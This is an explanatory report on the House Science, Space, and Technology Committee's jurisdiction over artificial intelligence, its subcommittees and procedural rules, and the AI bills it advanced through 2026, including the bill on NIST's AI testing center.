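# The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee and artificial intelligence: jurisdiction and subcommittees

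## What gives the House Science Committee authority over AI?

The Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, usually called the House Science Committee, is a permanent ("standing") committee of the US House of Representatives. It has authority over artificial intelligence (AI) because it reviews civilian research across the federal government and writes the laws for many of the agencies that do or fund that research. One of these agencies develops measurement standards and tests advanced AI models, another funds computer science at universities, and a third runs several of the country's largest supercomputers. House rules do not list AI itself among the committee's subjects.

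### Origin and leadership

The House created the committee in response to Sputnik 1, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched on October 4, 1957. On March 5, 1958, the House first set up a temporary select committee to study space exploration, according to the National Archives' *Guide to House Records*. The select committee's members drafted the law that created NASA. On July 21, the House established a standing Committee on Science and Astronautics, according to the National Archives' *Congress and the Early Exploration of Space*. The House Science Committee's *Committee History* describes it as the first standing committee since 1892 to start with an entirely new area of jurisdiction.

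The new committee covered more than space from the beginning. It took over the National Bureau of Standards and science scholarships from the committee now named Energy and Commerce, and its first agencies also included the National Science Foundation. The House added nonnuclear energy research in 1975 and nuclear research in 1977, and in 1981 it explicitly listed the government's nonmilitary energy laboratories among the committee's subjects. The House therefore wrote the parts of the jurisdiction that now matter most for AI between 1958 and 1981, without today's AI in mind.

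The House Science Committee's official roster from May 2025 lists 21 Republicans and 18 Democrats, with one seat vacant. The chairman is Brian Babin, a Texas Republican. According to COSSA's *119th Congress*, a profile from a social science association, Babin took over in early 2025 from Frank Lucas, who had reached the Republican term limit for committee leaders. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, has been the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party, since 2023.

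These positions are about to change. Democrats won the House in the November 2026 election, and the new Congress opens in January 2027. Lofgren said the morning after the election that she would seek the chair, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). Her legislative priorities are AI, quantum technology and fusion energy, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026), though she expects politics to make AI bills harder than the others.

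### How a committee gets power over a subject

Under long-standing precedent, a House committee may not report a bill unless the House has referred the subject to it. Clause 1 of House Rule X lists the standing committees and the subjects that belong to each. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker compares its contents with those lists and refers it to the matching committee or committees.

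The committee can then hold hearings, where witnesses testify and answer members' questions. If the chair wants the bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. If the vote succeeds, the committee returns the bill to the House with a written explanation, called a report. The committee can also take no action on the bill, and the House generally defers to that choice.

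The *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2019) required the chair to announce a hearing a week ahead and publish a bill's text 48 hours before a markup. Two members were enough to take testimony under the rules.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the government's AI testing center into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On December 1, 2026, one of its subcommittees heard testimony from the mathematician Terence Tao and three other witnesses on what AI is doing for research and daily life, according to the committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026).

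Committees can hold hearings without a bill, so congressional specialists distinguish legislative jurisdiction, the authority to receive and report bills, from oversight jurisdiction, the authority to examine how agencies and programs are doing. The distinction matters for AI because the Science Committee's oversight jurisdiction is broader than its legislative jurisdiction.

### The fourteen subjects in Rule X

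In the House Manual (the annotated rulebook of the House of Representatives) for the 119th Congress, paragraph (p) of clause 1 lists fourteen items for the Science Committee. Four concern space: astronautical research, NASA, the National Space Council and outer space. Another four are civil aviation research, environmental research, marine research and the National Weather Service, and a ninth is the commercial application of energy technology. AI is relevant to these nine mainly as a tool. For example, a bill on machine-learning weather forecasts would go to the committee because it concerned the Weather Service, regardless of the forecasting method.

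The remaining five bear on AI more directly.

Item 7 covers the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), along with the standardization of weights and measures and the metric system. NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its work on AI includes methods for measuring what a model can do and how often it fails. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Because the rule names NIST, a bill giving the agency a new AI task belongs to the committee regardless of whether AI is considered a science, a product or an industry.

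Item 10 is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and science education. NSF leads the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 to give researchers computing power, data and software they could not otherwise afford. Item 13, science scholarships, is related and would cover a scholarship for AI students.

Item 1 covers energy research, development and demonstration, and all "federally owned or operated nonmilitary energy laboratories". This gives the committee jurisdiction over the civilian science programs of the Department of Energy (DOE), whose laboratories operate supercomputers that scientists use for simulation and AI. The Armed Services Committee has jurisdiction over the department's nuclear weapons agency, according to *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

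Item 14, the broadest, covers "scientific research, development, and demonstration, and projects therefor," and isn't limited to any agency or discipline. AI is a field of scientific research, so a bill to fund or organize civilian AI research falls under this item even if the bill doesn't mention NIST, NSF or the Department of Energy. The item covers working out how to make something, making it and showing that it works, but other committees have stronger claims to bills that regulate companies selling the finished product.

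Old rulings in the Manual give some sense of how the House reads the list. A measure on a distant subject can fall under the committee's jurisdiction if it names an agency such as NASA, while a mention of research may not be enough. In January 1980 the committee received a resolution condemning the Soviet Union for sending a person into internal exile. The resolution also recommended that NASA, the Bureau of Standards and NSF put off official travel to the Soviet Union, and the committee had jurisdiction over it. In 2002, a bill transferring an interest in a federal fisheries research laboratory belonged to Natural Resources, not Science.

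### How the list reaches AI and the White House science office

Paragraph (p) does not mention artificial intelligence or the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the President on science and coordinates research across agencies. The committee's 2019 rulebook lists the same fourteen items in nearly identical words, so the House has not added either one since then, despite the rise of large AI models.

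Both do appear in the description of subcommittees in the House Science Committee's *Jurisdiction and Rules*. That text divides work within the committee but cannot expand the committee's jurisdiction, because a committee may not adopt rules inconsistent with those of the House, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*.

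The authority has to come from Rule X itself, which supplies it in two provisions. Item 14, which covers scientific research, is the natural basis for legislation. A bill telling OSTP to draw up a plan for federal AI research would concern scientific research, whichever office drafted the plan. Clause 3(k) is the basis for oversight. It requires the committee to continually review "laws, programs, and Government activities relating to nonmilitary research and development", which include coordinating civilian research. AIP accordingly counts OSTP within the committee's jurisdiction, and OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, appeared at one of its subcommittee hearings in January 2026.

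Clause 2 requires standing committees to review the laws and agencies within their own subjects. Clause 3(k) also allows the Science Committee to review any civilian research program, including an AI project at a health agency whose governing laws are under another committee's jurisdiction. The clause does not give the Science Committee the power to report a bill on that agency.

The Science Committee has the broadest mandate to examine civilian AI research, but not the only one. The committee's own history overstates its review function by calling it an "exclusive responsibility among all Congressional Standing Committees". Clause 3(k) does not contain the word "exclusive", although another part of clause 3 uses it for some of the Intelligence Committee's work. Energy and Commerce has its own review duty, which includes nonmilitary nuclear energy research, and Oversight and Government Reform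 reviews the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP.

### When a bill belongs to several committees

AI bills often mix research with other subjects, and the House has rules for dividing such bills among committees. For example, a hypothetical three-part bill might direct NIST to write a test for AI systems that give medical advice, direct NSF to fund research on such systems, and require companies to show their customers the test results.

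Before 1975 the whole bill would have gone to one committee, since the House had no procedure for sharing it. A reform that the House adopted in 1974, effective the following January, let the Speaker refer a bill to more than one. The present procedure is set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, a 2020 guide from Congress's own research staff, and would run roughly as follows for the invented bill:

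1. The House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who makes these decisions for the Speaker, compares each provision with Rule X. The NIST and NSF parts point to Science. The part about customers points to Energy and Commerce, whose subjects include consumer protection.
2. Both committees receive the entire bill, but each may act only on the provisions within its jurisdiction. If a committee recommends changes outside its subjects, a member can object on the House floor.
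3. The Speaker names one of the two as the primary committee, meaning the one with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. Speaker Tip O'Neill adopted this as a policy in 1983, and House rules have required it since 1995.
4. Once the primary committee has reported, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the other. A committee that misses the deadline loses its chance to act on the bill.

The Speaker can also refer a bill to another committee after the first has reported it, always with a time limit. The Speaker can split a bill among committees but rarely does.

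Being the primary committee is valuable because the Speaker seldom gives that committee a deadline. The invented bill has no obvious primary committee, because two of its three parts concern research but someone could fairly argue that its main purpose is the third, the duty on companies. Whoever writes a bill can influence the referral somewhat by choosing what to include, and without the third part this bill would probably go to Science alone.

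Since 2003 the Speaker has been able, in "extraordinary circumstances", to refer a bill to several committees without naming a primary one. The Congressional Research Service counted three such referrals by March 2020, all involving the Medicare prescription drug benefit. Ordinary multiple referral is far more common. In 1989 the Science Committee and four others shared a bill to coordinate federal research on groundwater contamination. A bill to coordinate AI research across the government could easily go to as many committees.

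If the Speaker refers a public bill to the wrong committee and nobody corrects the error, the referral in effect gives that committee jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service reads the precedents as extending to later bills of the same type, and adds that once a bill becomes law, the House presumes that amendments to it belong to the committee where it originated. Early referrals therefore matter for a subject not named in Rule X, because each can strengthen a committee's claim to the next bill.

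A mistaken referral helps a committee's case for jurisdiction but does not override the written list. Committees can correct a wrong referral, most often by unanimous consent. The rulings on mistaken referrals are also old, going back to a collection of precedents published in 1907. Under the House of Representatives' *Rule XII*, in its text for the 109th Congress (2005 to 2007), precedents from before 1975 apply only as far as they serve the rule's aim of letting each committee consider the provisions within its jurisdiction.

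### Authorization and appropriation

The Science Committee writes authorizations for agencies under its jurisdiction, but it does not control their money. Authorizations are laws that create a program or define its work, and they may set a ceiling on spending. The money comes through appropriations, which Rule X assigns to a separate Appropriations Committee.

Suppose Congress passes a Science Committee bill that creates an AI testing program at NIST and authorizes $40 million a year for three years. NIST cannot spend any of that $120 million until Congress appropriates it. If the annual appropriations laws provide $25 million in the first year, $10 million in the second and nothing in the third, the program receives $35 million, less than a third of the authorized amount. The program still exists in law in the third year but gets no new money.

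Congress also sometimes keeps funding a program after its authorization has run out. This is common enough that Rule X requires the Science Committee and most other standing committees to try to list such programs in the plan they adopt at the start of each Congress.

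## How do the subcommittees divide the work on AI?

Most of the House Science Committee's work on AI falls to its Subcommittee on Research and Technology, which covers NIST, NSF and OSTP. The Subcommittee on Energy covers the Department of Energy's civilian laboratories, and the Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight can look into anything within the committee's jurisdiction. The committee's chairman decides which bills the subcommittees receive, approves every investigation and issues the subpoenas.

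The committee sets this division in its own rules. Its members adopted the current rules by voice vote on February 5, 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Publication of Committee Rules* (2025), and the rules apply only to the 119th Congress.

### The five subcommittees

Rule VI of the committee's rules creates five standing subcommittees and lists the subjects that belong to each.

Research and Technology has by far the longest list. Besides the three agencies, it includes all scientific research, "computing, communications, networking, and information technology", technical standards, cybersecurity standards, semiconductors and quantum information science. This subcommittee would normally receive bills about NIST's tests of AI models, AI research at universities, or a White House plan for such research.

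The list also includes patents, international technology trade, and tax, antitrust and regulatory policy related to developing technology. Other House committees write most of the law on those subjects, so these entries are more useful for justifying a hearing than a bill.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee. The Clerk of the House's *Research and Technology Subcommittee* roster lists Haley Stevens of Michigan first among the Democrats, where the ranking member normally appears.

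The Energy Subcommittee's jurisdiction includes the Department of Energy's laboratories, science activities and cybersecurity, as well as research on nuclear, solar and fossil energy. Its role in AI comes mainly from the laboratories' supercomputers. The chairman is Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, according to Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*. Cama (2025) reported in *Democrats pick new Science subcommittee leaders* that Deborah Ross of North Carolina became the ranking member in February 2025.

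Investigations and Oversight, chaired by Georgia Republican Rich McCormick, has no agency or field of its own. Rule VI gives it only "general and special investigative authority on all matters within the jurisdiction of the Committee", so a bill would have little reason to go there. Under an earlier Democratic majority, its role was to coordinate and direct oversight across the whole committee, according to the House Science Committee's *117th Congress Oversight Plan* (2021). The other four subcommittees can also conduct oversight, because their lists of responsibilities all end with "relevant oversight". If NIST mishandled a test of an AI model, either McCormick's subcommittee or Obernolte's could hold a hearing on it.

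The remaining two, the Environment Subcommittee and the Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee, deal with AI mostly as a tool, for example in weather forecasting at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration or in drones and spacecraft.

The subcommittees' jurisdictions overlap, so a bill can fall under more than one. For example, a hypothetical bill might give university researchers time on a supercomputer at an Energy Department laboratory and have NSF choose the projects. The Energy Subcommittee has jurisdiction over the laboratory, while Research and Technology has jurisdiction over NSF, university research and computing. Rule VI lets the committee chairman send such a bill to both, and either subcommittee's chair may ask for it.

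A subcommittee that receives a bill can hold hearings on it, mark it up and report it to the full committee. The full committee should then wait 48 hours, where practicable, before taking up the subcommittee's report. Only the full committee can send the bill to the House.

### Artificial intelligence in the committee's own wording

The House Science Committee's web page for the Research and Technology Subcommittee lists "Emerging technology policy, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, and quantum" among its subjects, but the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the rules the committee adopted in 2025. The two descriptions of the subcommittee also differ in several other places. The committee's 2019 rules, available on the government's govinfo site, differ from both.

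| Subject in the Research and Technology list | 2019 rules | 2025 rules | Current web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | No | No | Yes |
| Quantum technology | No | Yes | Yes |
| Semiconductors | No | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity standards | No | Yes | No |
| Innovation programs at the Economic Development Administration | No | No | Yes |

The web text seems to be left over from the last Democratic majority. Almost the same words appear on the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology (116th Congress)*, a page on the Democrats' website labeled for the 2019–2020 Congress. The older page has "Chairwoman" where the current one has "Chairman", which fits Eddie Bernice Johnson's time as chair. The rules the committee adopted in 2019 do not contain this text either. It may come from the rules of a later Congress, or staff may have written it only for the website.

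Other parts of the House Science Committee's site are up to date. For example, the description of the Energy Subcommittee matches the 2025 rules, including the entry on the department's cybersecurity, which was not in the 2019 version.

The adopted rules govern, but the difference has little practical effect on AI. A bill on AI research or AI standards fits several entries in the 2025 list, including scientific research, computing and NIST. The chairman can also send a subcommittee "other appropriate matters". Still, between 2019 and 2025 the committee added semiconductors and quantum information science but not AI, which is a little odd because "scientific research" already covered those two narrower subjects.

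### What the chairman controls

A bill does not have to go through a subcommittee. Under Rule VI, the chairman is to refer bills promptly to the appropriate subcommittee "unless the Chair deems consideration is to be by the Committee". The chairman also decides which subjects the full committee keeps. In June 2026, for example, the full committee marked up AI bills, according to the House Science Committee.

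The chairman also influences how the subcommittees handle their assigned work. He assigns their members, though he needs the ranking member's agreement for the Democratic seats. Subcommittee chairs need his agreement on meeting dates. He and the ranking member can vote in every subcommittee.

He also sets the balance between the parties, but the majority's share of seats on a subcommittee may not be smaller than its share on the full committee. The Clerk's roster for Research and Technology has seven Republicans and five Democrats, not counting Babin and Lofgren, who belong to it automatically. That gives Republicans a larger share than they have on the full committee, whose May 2025 roster has 21 Republicans and 18 Democrats.

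Under Rule VIII, any investigation "undertaken in the name of the Committee" needs the chairman's approval, but a subcommittee may conduct general oversight of its own subjects without it. McCormick could therefore hold a hearing on how NIST runs its AI testing center as long as Babin, the committee chairman, agreed to the date, but he would need Babin's approval to open a committee investigation of the center. The rules do not define where general oversight ends and an investigation begins, so in practice the chairman decides.

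Rule IX lets the chairman issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. If an AI company refused to give Babin its internal safety tests, he could subpoena them without Lofgren's consent or a committee vote. He would have to notify her before issuing the subpoena and, if practicable, consult her at least 24 hours ahead.

After consulting the ranking member, the chairman can also authorize a deposition, in which a committee member or committee lawyer questions a witness outside a hearing. In 2019 the committee's rule let the chair authorize staff to take depositions and did not mention consulting the ranking member.

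Common-law privileges that protect witnesses in court, such as the confidentiality of talks between a company and its lawyers, apply in committee proceedings only if the chairman accepts them. A witness can appeal the chairman's decision to the full committee.

Babin, the chairman, can start an inquiry into AI by himself, but issuing its findings as the committee's own requires a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum. The committee may not normally print an investigative report that has not been approved this way.

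### What the minority can do without subpoenas

The ranking member can write to an agency or an AI company and ask for documents, but the recipient has no legal duty to comply. The minority's other means are mostly ways of getting its questions and objections on the record:

- **Witnesses.** If a majority of the minority's members ask before a hearing ends, they may call their own witnesses for at least one day on the same subject. With 18 Democrats on the full committee, that takes ten of them.
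- **Questions.** Questioning alternates between the parties, with five minutes for each member. Members then have ten days to send the witnesses further questions in writing, and the answers go into the hearing record.
- **Votes.** Any three members can force a recorded vote, which shows how each member voted.
- **Dissent.** Members who disagree with an investigative report can file their own views if they give notice when the committee approves it.
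- **Money and publicity.** The ranking member directs one-third of the committee's budget, after an adjustment for shared administrative staff, and may run a separate website.

The budget share is probably the most useful of these for a technical subject like AI. It pays for staff who can read an agency's documents and draft bills, and it does not depend on the chairman's goodwill from one hearing to the next.

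### Research and Technology at work

The subcommittee held a hearing in April 2025 on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. The House Science Committee listed four witnesses: three policy specialists from the R Street Institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Institute for Progress, and Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI.

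Under the committee's rules, witnesses from outside government must disclose any funding related to the hearing that they received from the federal government or foreign governments in the past 36 months. They must also state whether they are directors, officers or advisers of an organization with an interest in the subject. These disclosures matter for AI hearings because companies and foundations with a stake in AI policy support much of the expertise on it. However, the funding disclosure covers money from governments but not from companies.

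At a hearing on January 14, 2026, titled "Advancing America's AI Action Plan", the subcommittee questioned OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, about the Trump administration's AI strategy. In his opening statement, Obernolte said that AI would drive innovation worldwide and that it was critical for Congress to enact "an appropriate federal framework" for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

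Such a framework could extend well beyond research and standards to subjects on which the Science Committee cannot report a bill. Obernolte's subcommittee has jurisdiction over OSTP, so he could still raise the framework with Kratsios at a hearing.

In February 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, received a request to review federal and state rules on AI. A GAO review suits questions that would take a subcommittee's staff months to answer, because professional auditors do the fact-finding. However, the requesters give up control of the review's timing and conclusions.

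The subcommittee's hearing with Terence Tao on December 1, 2026, did not concern a particular agency. The rules also allow this kind of hearing, since they authorize each subcommittee to hold "forecasting" hearings and "conduct inquiries into the future" in its subject areas.

### Oversight and investigations

The committee was interested in overseeing AI before the current wave of chatbots. In its 2021 oversight plan, it grouped AI with autonomous vehicles, deepfakes and gene editing, and warned that such technologies could threaten safety, security and privacy where companies were selling them faster than standards and public policy could develop. The committee also promised to examine NIST's role in testing facial recognition, which it described as prone to misidentifying people of color.

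In December 2023, when Frank Lucas was chairman, committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about its funding of AI safety research. Such a letter has no legal force, but an agency has good reason to answer it because the committee writes the laws that govern the agency, and some of the signers would be in charge whichever party held the majority.

On September 10, 2026, Babin and McCormick began an inquiry into foreign influence on AI policy. The subject doesn't clearly belong to any one agency, so it suits McCormick's subcommittee, whose jurisdiction isn't limited to a fixed list. Rule VIII's approval requirement was not an obstacle, because Babin, the committee chairman, was co-leading the inquiry. If a recipient refused to cooperate, he could follow up with a subpoena.

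On September 15 Babin issued a statement after a briefing on a cyber incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Members use briefings to learn what happened, usually in private and without sworn testimony. Neither the briefing nor the statement is an investigation under Rule VIII, although either could lead to one.

By the same test, the hearings with Kratsios and Tao were general oversight, and the GAO request was for an audit. Of the committee's 2026 AI work described here, only the foreign-influence inquiry resembles a committee investigation.

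### What changes in January 2027

House committees adopt their rules at the start of each Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the 2025 rules lapse when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027. The subcommittees' jurisdiction lists and the chairman's delegated subpoena power lapse with them until the new committee adopts its own rules, which in 2025 took until early February.

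The Democrats won in November 2026, so they will choose the next chair. As of early December 2026, Lofgren is still only a candidate. The Republicans last chose a chair in December 2024, when their steering committee picked Babin, who ran unopposed, according to Axios' *Babin wins House Science gavel* (2024). COSSA noted that Babin had chaired the Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee.

Whoever becomes chair will probably have the same powers as Babin. The 2019 rules, adopted under a Democratic majority, gave the chair the same control over referrals, investigations and subpoenas. Obernolte, Weber and McCormick will lose their subcommittee chairs, since those go to the majority party. The senior Republican will take over the ranking member's rights to notice, witnesses and a third of the budget.

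The five subcommittees will probably remain. The committee had the same five under Democrats in 2019 and 2021 and under Republicans in 2025. The new majority could merge or rename them, or add AI to the Research and Technology Subcommittee's listed jurisdiction. It doesn't need permission from the rest of the House as long as the listed jurisdiction stays within House Rule X.

The change matters more for unfinished inquiries than for the committee's structure. If the new rules keep the present approval requirement, the investigation into foreign influence on AI policy will need the new chair's approval to continue in the committee's name. The current rules also required the chair to submit an oversight plan by March 1 of the Congress's first year. If that deadline stays, the next plan will give an early indication of which AI questions the Democrats intend to pursue.

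## What has the committee done about AI through NIST, NSF, OSTP and the Department of Energy?

The House Science Committee has mostly used its authority over these four bodies to fund AI research and education, to have NIST develop tests and standards that companies may choose to use, and to make federal agencies coordinate. It has placed few duties on companies. Its main AI law dates from 2020, and the ten AI bills it approved in June 2026 have not become law.

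None of the four agencies regulates AI companies, which explains much of this. A bill that puts duties on companies would probably also have to go through the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The committee's leaders also prefer voluntary standards to regulation. In 2024, then-chairman Frank Lucas said that the year's AI bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", FedScoop reported. Babin described voluntary standards as "something this Committee is very familiar with" in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*.

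### The National AI Initiative Act of 2020

Eddie Bernice Johnson, then the chairwoman, and Lucas, then the ranking member, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in March 2020. It gave each of the four bodies a part in a national AI research program:

- OSTP got an office to coordinate federal AI work, and its director became co-chair of a committee of the agencies involved.
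- NIST had two years to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. It published the framework in January 2023.
- NSF was to fund AI research, education and research institutes. It also had to set up a task force with OSTP to plan the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which opened as a pilot in January 2024.
- The Department of Energy was to run an AI research program using its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data.

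For fiscal years 2021 to 2025, the Act authorized about $4.8 billion for NSF, $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy and $390 million for NIST.

Johnson and Lucas's bill never passed the House on its own. Members attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which often carries bills on other subjects because Congress passes it every year. President Trump vetoed that year's NDAA for reasons unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, so the bill became law in 2021 even though its title says 2020.

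Although Congress passed the 2020 Act as part of a defense law, the subject did not move to the Armed Services Committee. A 2026 bill on NIST's AI testing center would amend the Act, and the House referred that bill only to the Science Committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026).

### The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

Much of the CHIPS and Science Act, best known for its subsidies to semiconductor factories, authorizes research at agencies under the Science Committee's jurisdiction. The act wrote into law a new NSF directorate for turning research into usable technology and put AI first on the directorate's list of key technologies. It also directed NIST to continue and expand its AI work, and NSF to study offering scholarships to AI students who would then work for the government.

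Appropriations fell far short of the authorized sums. For fiscal 2023, the Act authorized about $11.9 billion for NSF, and Congress appropriated about $9.9 billion. For fiscal 2024, the authorization rose to about $15.6 billion while the appropriation fell to about $9.1 billion, a gap of roughly $6.5 billion. These figures cover all of NSF's work, so they don't show how much AI research went unfunded. An authorization doesn't guarantee an appropriation, and the same limit applies to the 2026 bills.

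### The markup of June 25, 2026

The committee approved ten AI bills in one morning, eight of them unanimously and the other two with a single vote against. Two of the ten would write existing programs into law: NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and NAIRR.

### The CAISI bill

The Commerce Department created CAISI, so it could close it without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), approved 29–0, would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the acronym. The bill's entry for the table of contents still uses the old name.

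The version that the committee took up, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have testing work roughly as follows:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the center publishes a definition of the AI systems it covers, meaning those that matter for national or economic security. The bill leaves the threshold to the center and the agencies it works with, which include OSTP.
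2. A developer may sign a voluntary agreement to have such a system tested. The tests look for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
3. The center decides whether to publish its evaluation, but it needs the company's consent to release information that the company supplied.
4. No federal, state or local government may use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

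The center would also evaluate AI systems from foreign adversaries, presumably using publicly available versions, and compare their abilities with those of American systems. It would study defenses against model theft, tampering and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It would help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards and check whether developers follow them, but the bill gives it no power to make or enforce rules.

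Members gave the center three more tasks by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, added standards for AI agents. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina added research on explaining how AI systems reach their outputs. George Whitesides of California added tracking trends in autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems do research with little human help.

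The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the center for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, Roll Call reported. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed and that the amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for the floor.

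Babin said that the right figure might be higher than $100 million, but he did not want the amount to endanger the bill. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that would also override state AI laws, would give the center $300 million over three years, the same annual rate as Obernolte's amendment.

The bill lets the center appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the right number. Fifteen is few for the center's list of duties, especially when AI companies are competing for the same people. The new section that gives the center its legal basis would expire five years after enactment.

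### NAIRR and the CREATE AI Act

The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385), also approved 29–0, would make NAIRR permanent, for use by researchers, teachers, students and small businesses.

Obernolte, who also sponsors this bill, argued that training advanced models takes more and more computing power. If only large companies can afford it, he said, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors". University researchers typically publish their methods, and they can study questions with no commercial value, including how a company's model fails. For that they need enough computing power to run large models themselves. The bill would create the institution, but how much open research it supported would depend on how much computing power Congress funded.

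The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the CREATE AI Act in MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) also lists the engineers' association IEEE-USA and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, as supporters.

### The other eight bills

Five of the remaining bills mainly assign work to NIST, and three to NSF. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* summarizes each.

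| Bill | Agency | What it would produce | Form | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | NIST | Guidelines for preparing federal datasets for AI training | Voluntary | 29–0 |
| READ AI Models Act | NIST | Templates for documenting AI models | Voluntary | 35–0 |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | NIST | Research and standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content | Voluntary | 35–0 |
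| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | NIST | A program and database for reporting flaws in AI systems | Voluntary | 29–0 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | NIST, with the Department of Energy | Better measures of data centers' energy and water use | Voluntary | 34–1 |
| NSF AI Education Act | NSF | Scholarships, fellowships and teacher training | Funding | 33–0 |
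| LIFT AI Act | NSF | AI literacy materials for schools | Funding | 34–1 |
| Workforce for AI Trust Act | NSF and NIST | Fellowships, and a framework of the skills AI jobs require | Funding and guidance | 35–0 |

The flaw-reporting bill comes closest to imposing a duty on companies, but reporting would be voluntary. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, compared the proposed database to the one NIST already runs for software vulnerabilities. The bill on deceptive AI would do less than its name suggests. It would help honest companies label what their systems generate, but a scammer could ignore the standards.

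Two Republicans cast the only votes against any of the ten bills. Mike Kennedy of Utah opposed the school literacy bill, and Daniel Webster of Florida opposed the data center bill. Neither explained his vote at the markup.

### The amendments that failed or never came up

Despite the near-unanimous votes, there was some disagreement about what the bills left out. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, said she had planned an amendment to the data center bill to have NIST examine how energy and water use affects surrounding communities. According to Roll Call, she said Republicans had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered it. She was not sure whether the decision came from Babin or his staff, and she did not offer the amendment.

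Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would automatically consider or adopt any amendment they offered. That does not really answer Rivas's complaint that she could not offer hers without risking the whole bill. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists her amendment as withdrawn, while the majority's record of the markup omits it.

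Lofgren made the same complaint more generally in her office's statement, *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026). She welcomed the bills but said the process had "strayed from the usual good faith efforts". The committee had voted down an amendment by Andrea Salinas of Oregon to allow up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools. Foushee lost a vote on writing ExpandAI, an existing NSF program, into law and withdrew a proposal for CAISI to assess AI's safety for children.

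### Where the bills stand

The House Science Committee says it approved another AI bill in July, the Utilize Standards for All Act, which promotes American participation in international AI standards. None of the AI bills the committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) in Broadband Breakfast. In mid-November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still showed the June markup as the latest action on the CAISI bill. The committee's page for the CREATE AI Act also lists no action after committee approval.

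On September 16, the House passed a bill meant to make data centers pay for the energy they need, according to ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026). That same week, some House Democrats urged Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

Any bill that has not become law when the Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. Several of these bills have already lapsed once. In September 2024 the committee approved nine AI bills, including earlier versions of the CREATE AI, NSF AI Education, LIFT AI and Workforce for AI Trust Acts, according to Axios' *House Science Committee AI bills* (2024). Two weeks later it approved a bill on reporting AI incidents and another on AI at the Department of Energy. Axios'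 *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported that Obernolte promised to fight for floor time for the incident bill.

Lofgren sponsors the Workforce for AI Trust Act and co-sponsors Babin's bill on federal data. If she becomes chair, she could bring the package back quickly, but that would not secure floor time or the Senate's agreement.

### The Department of Energy and the Genesis Mission

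The June package did not include a successor to the 2024 bill on AI at the Department of Energy, but the department's largest AI program has gone ahead on the President's authority.

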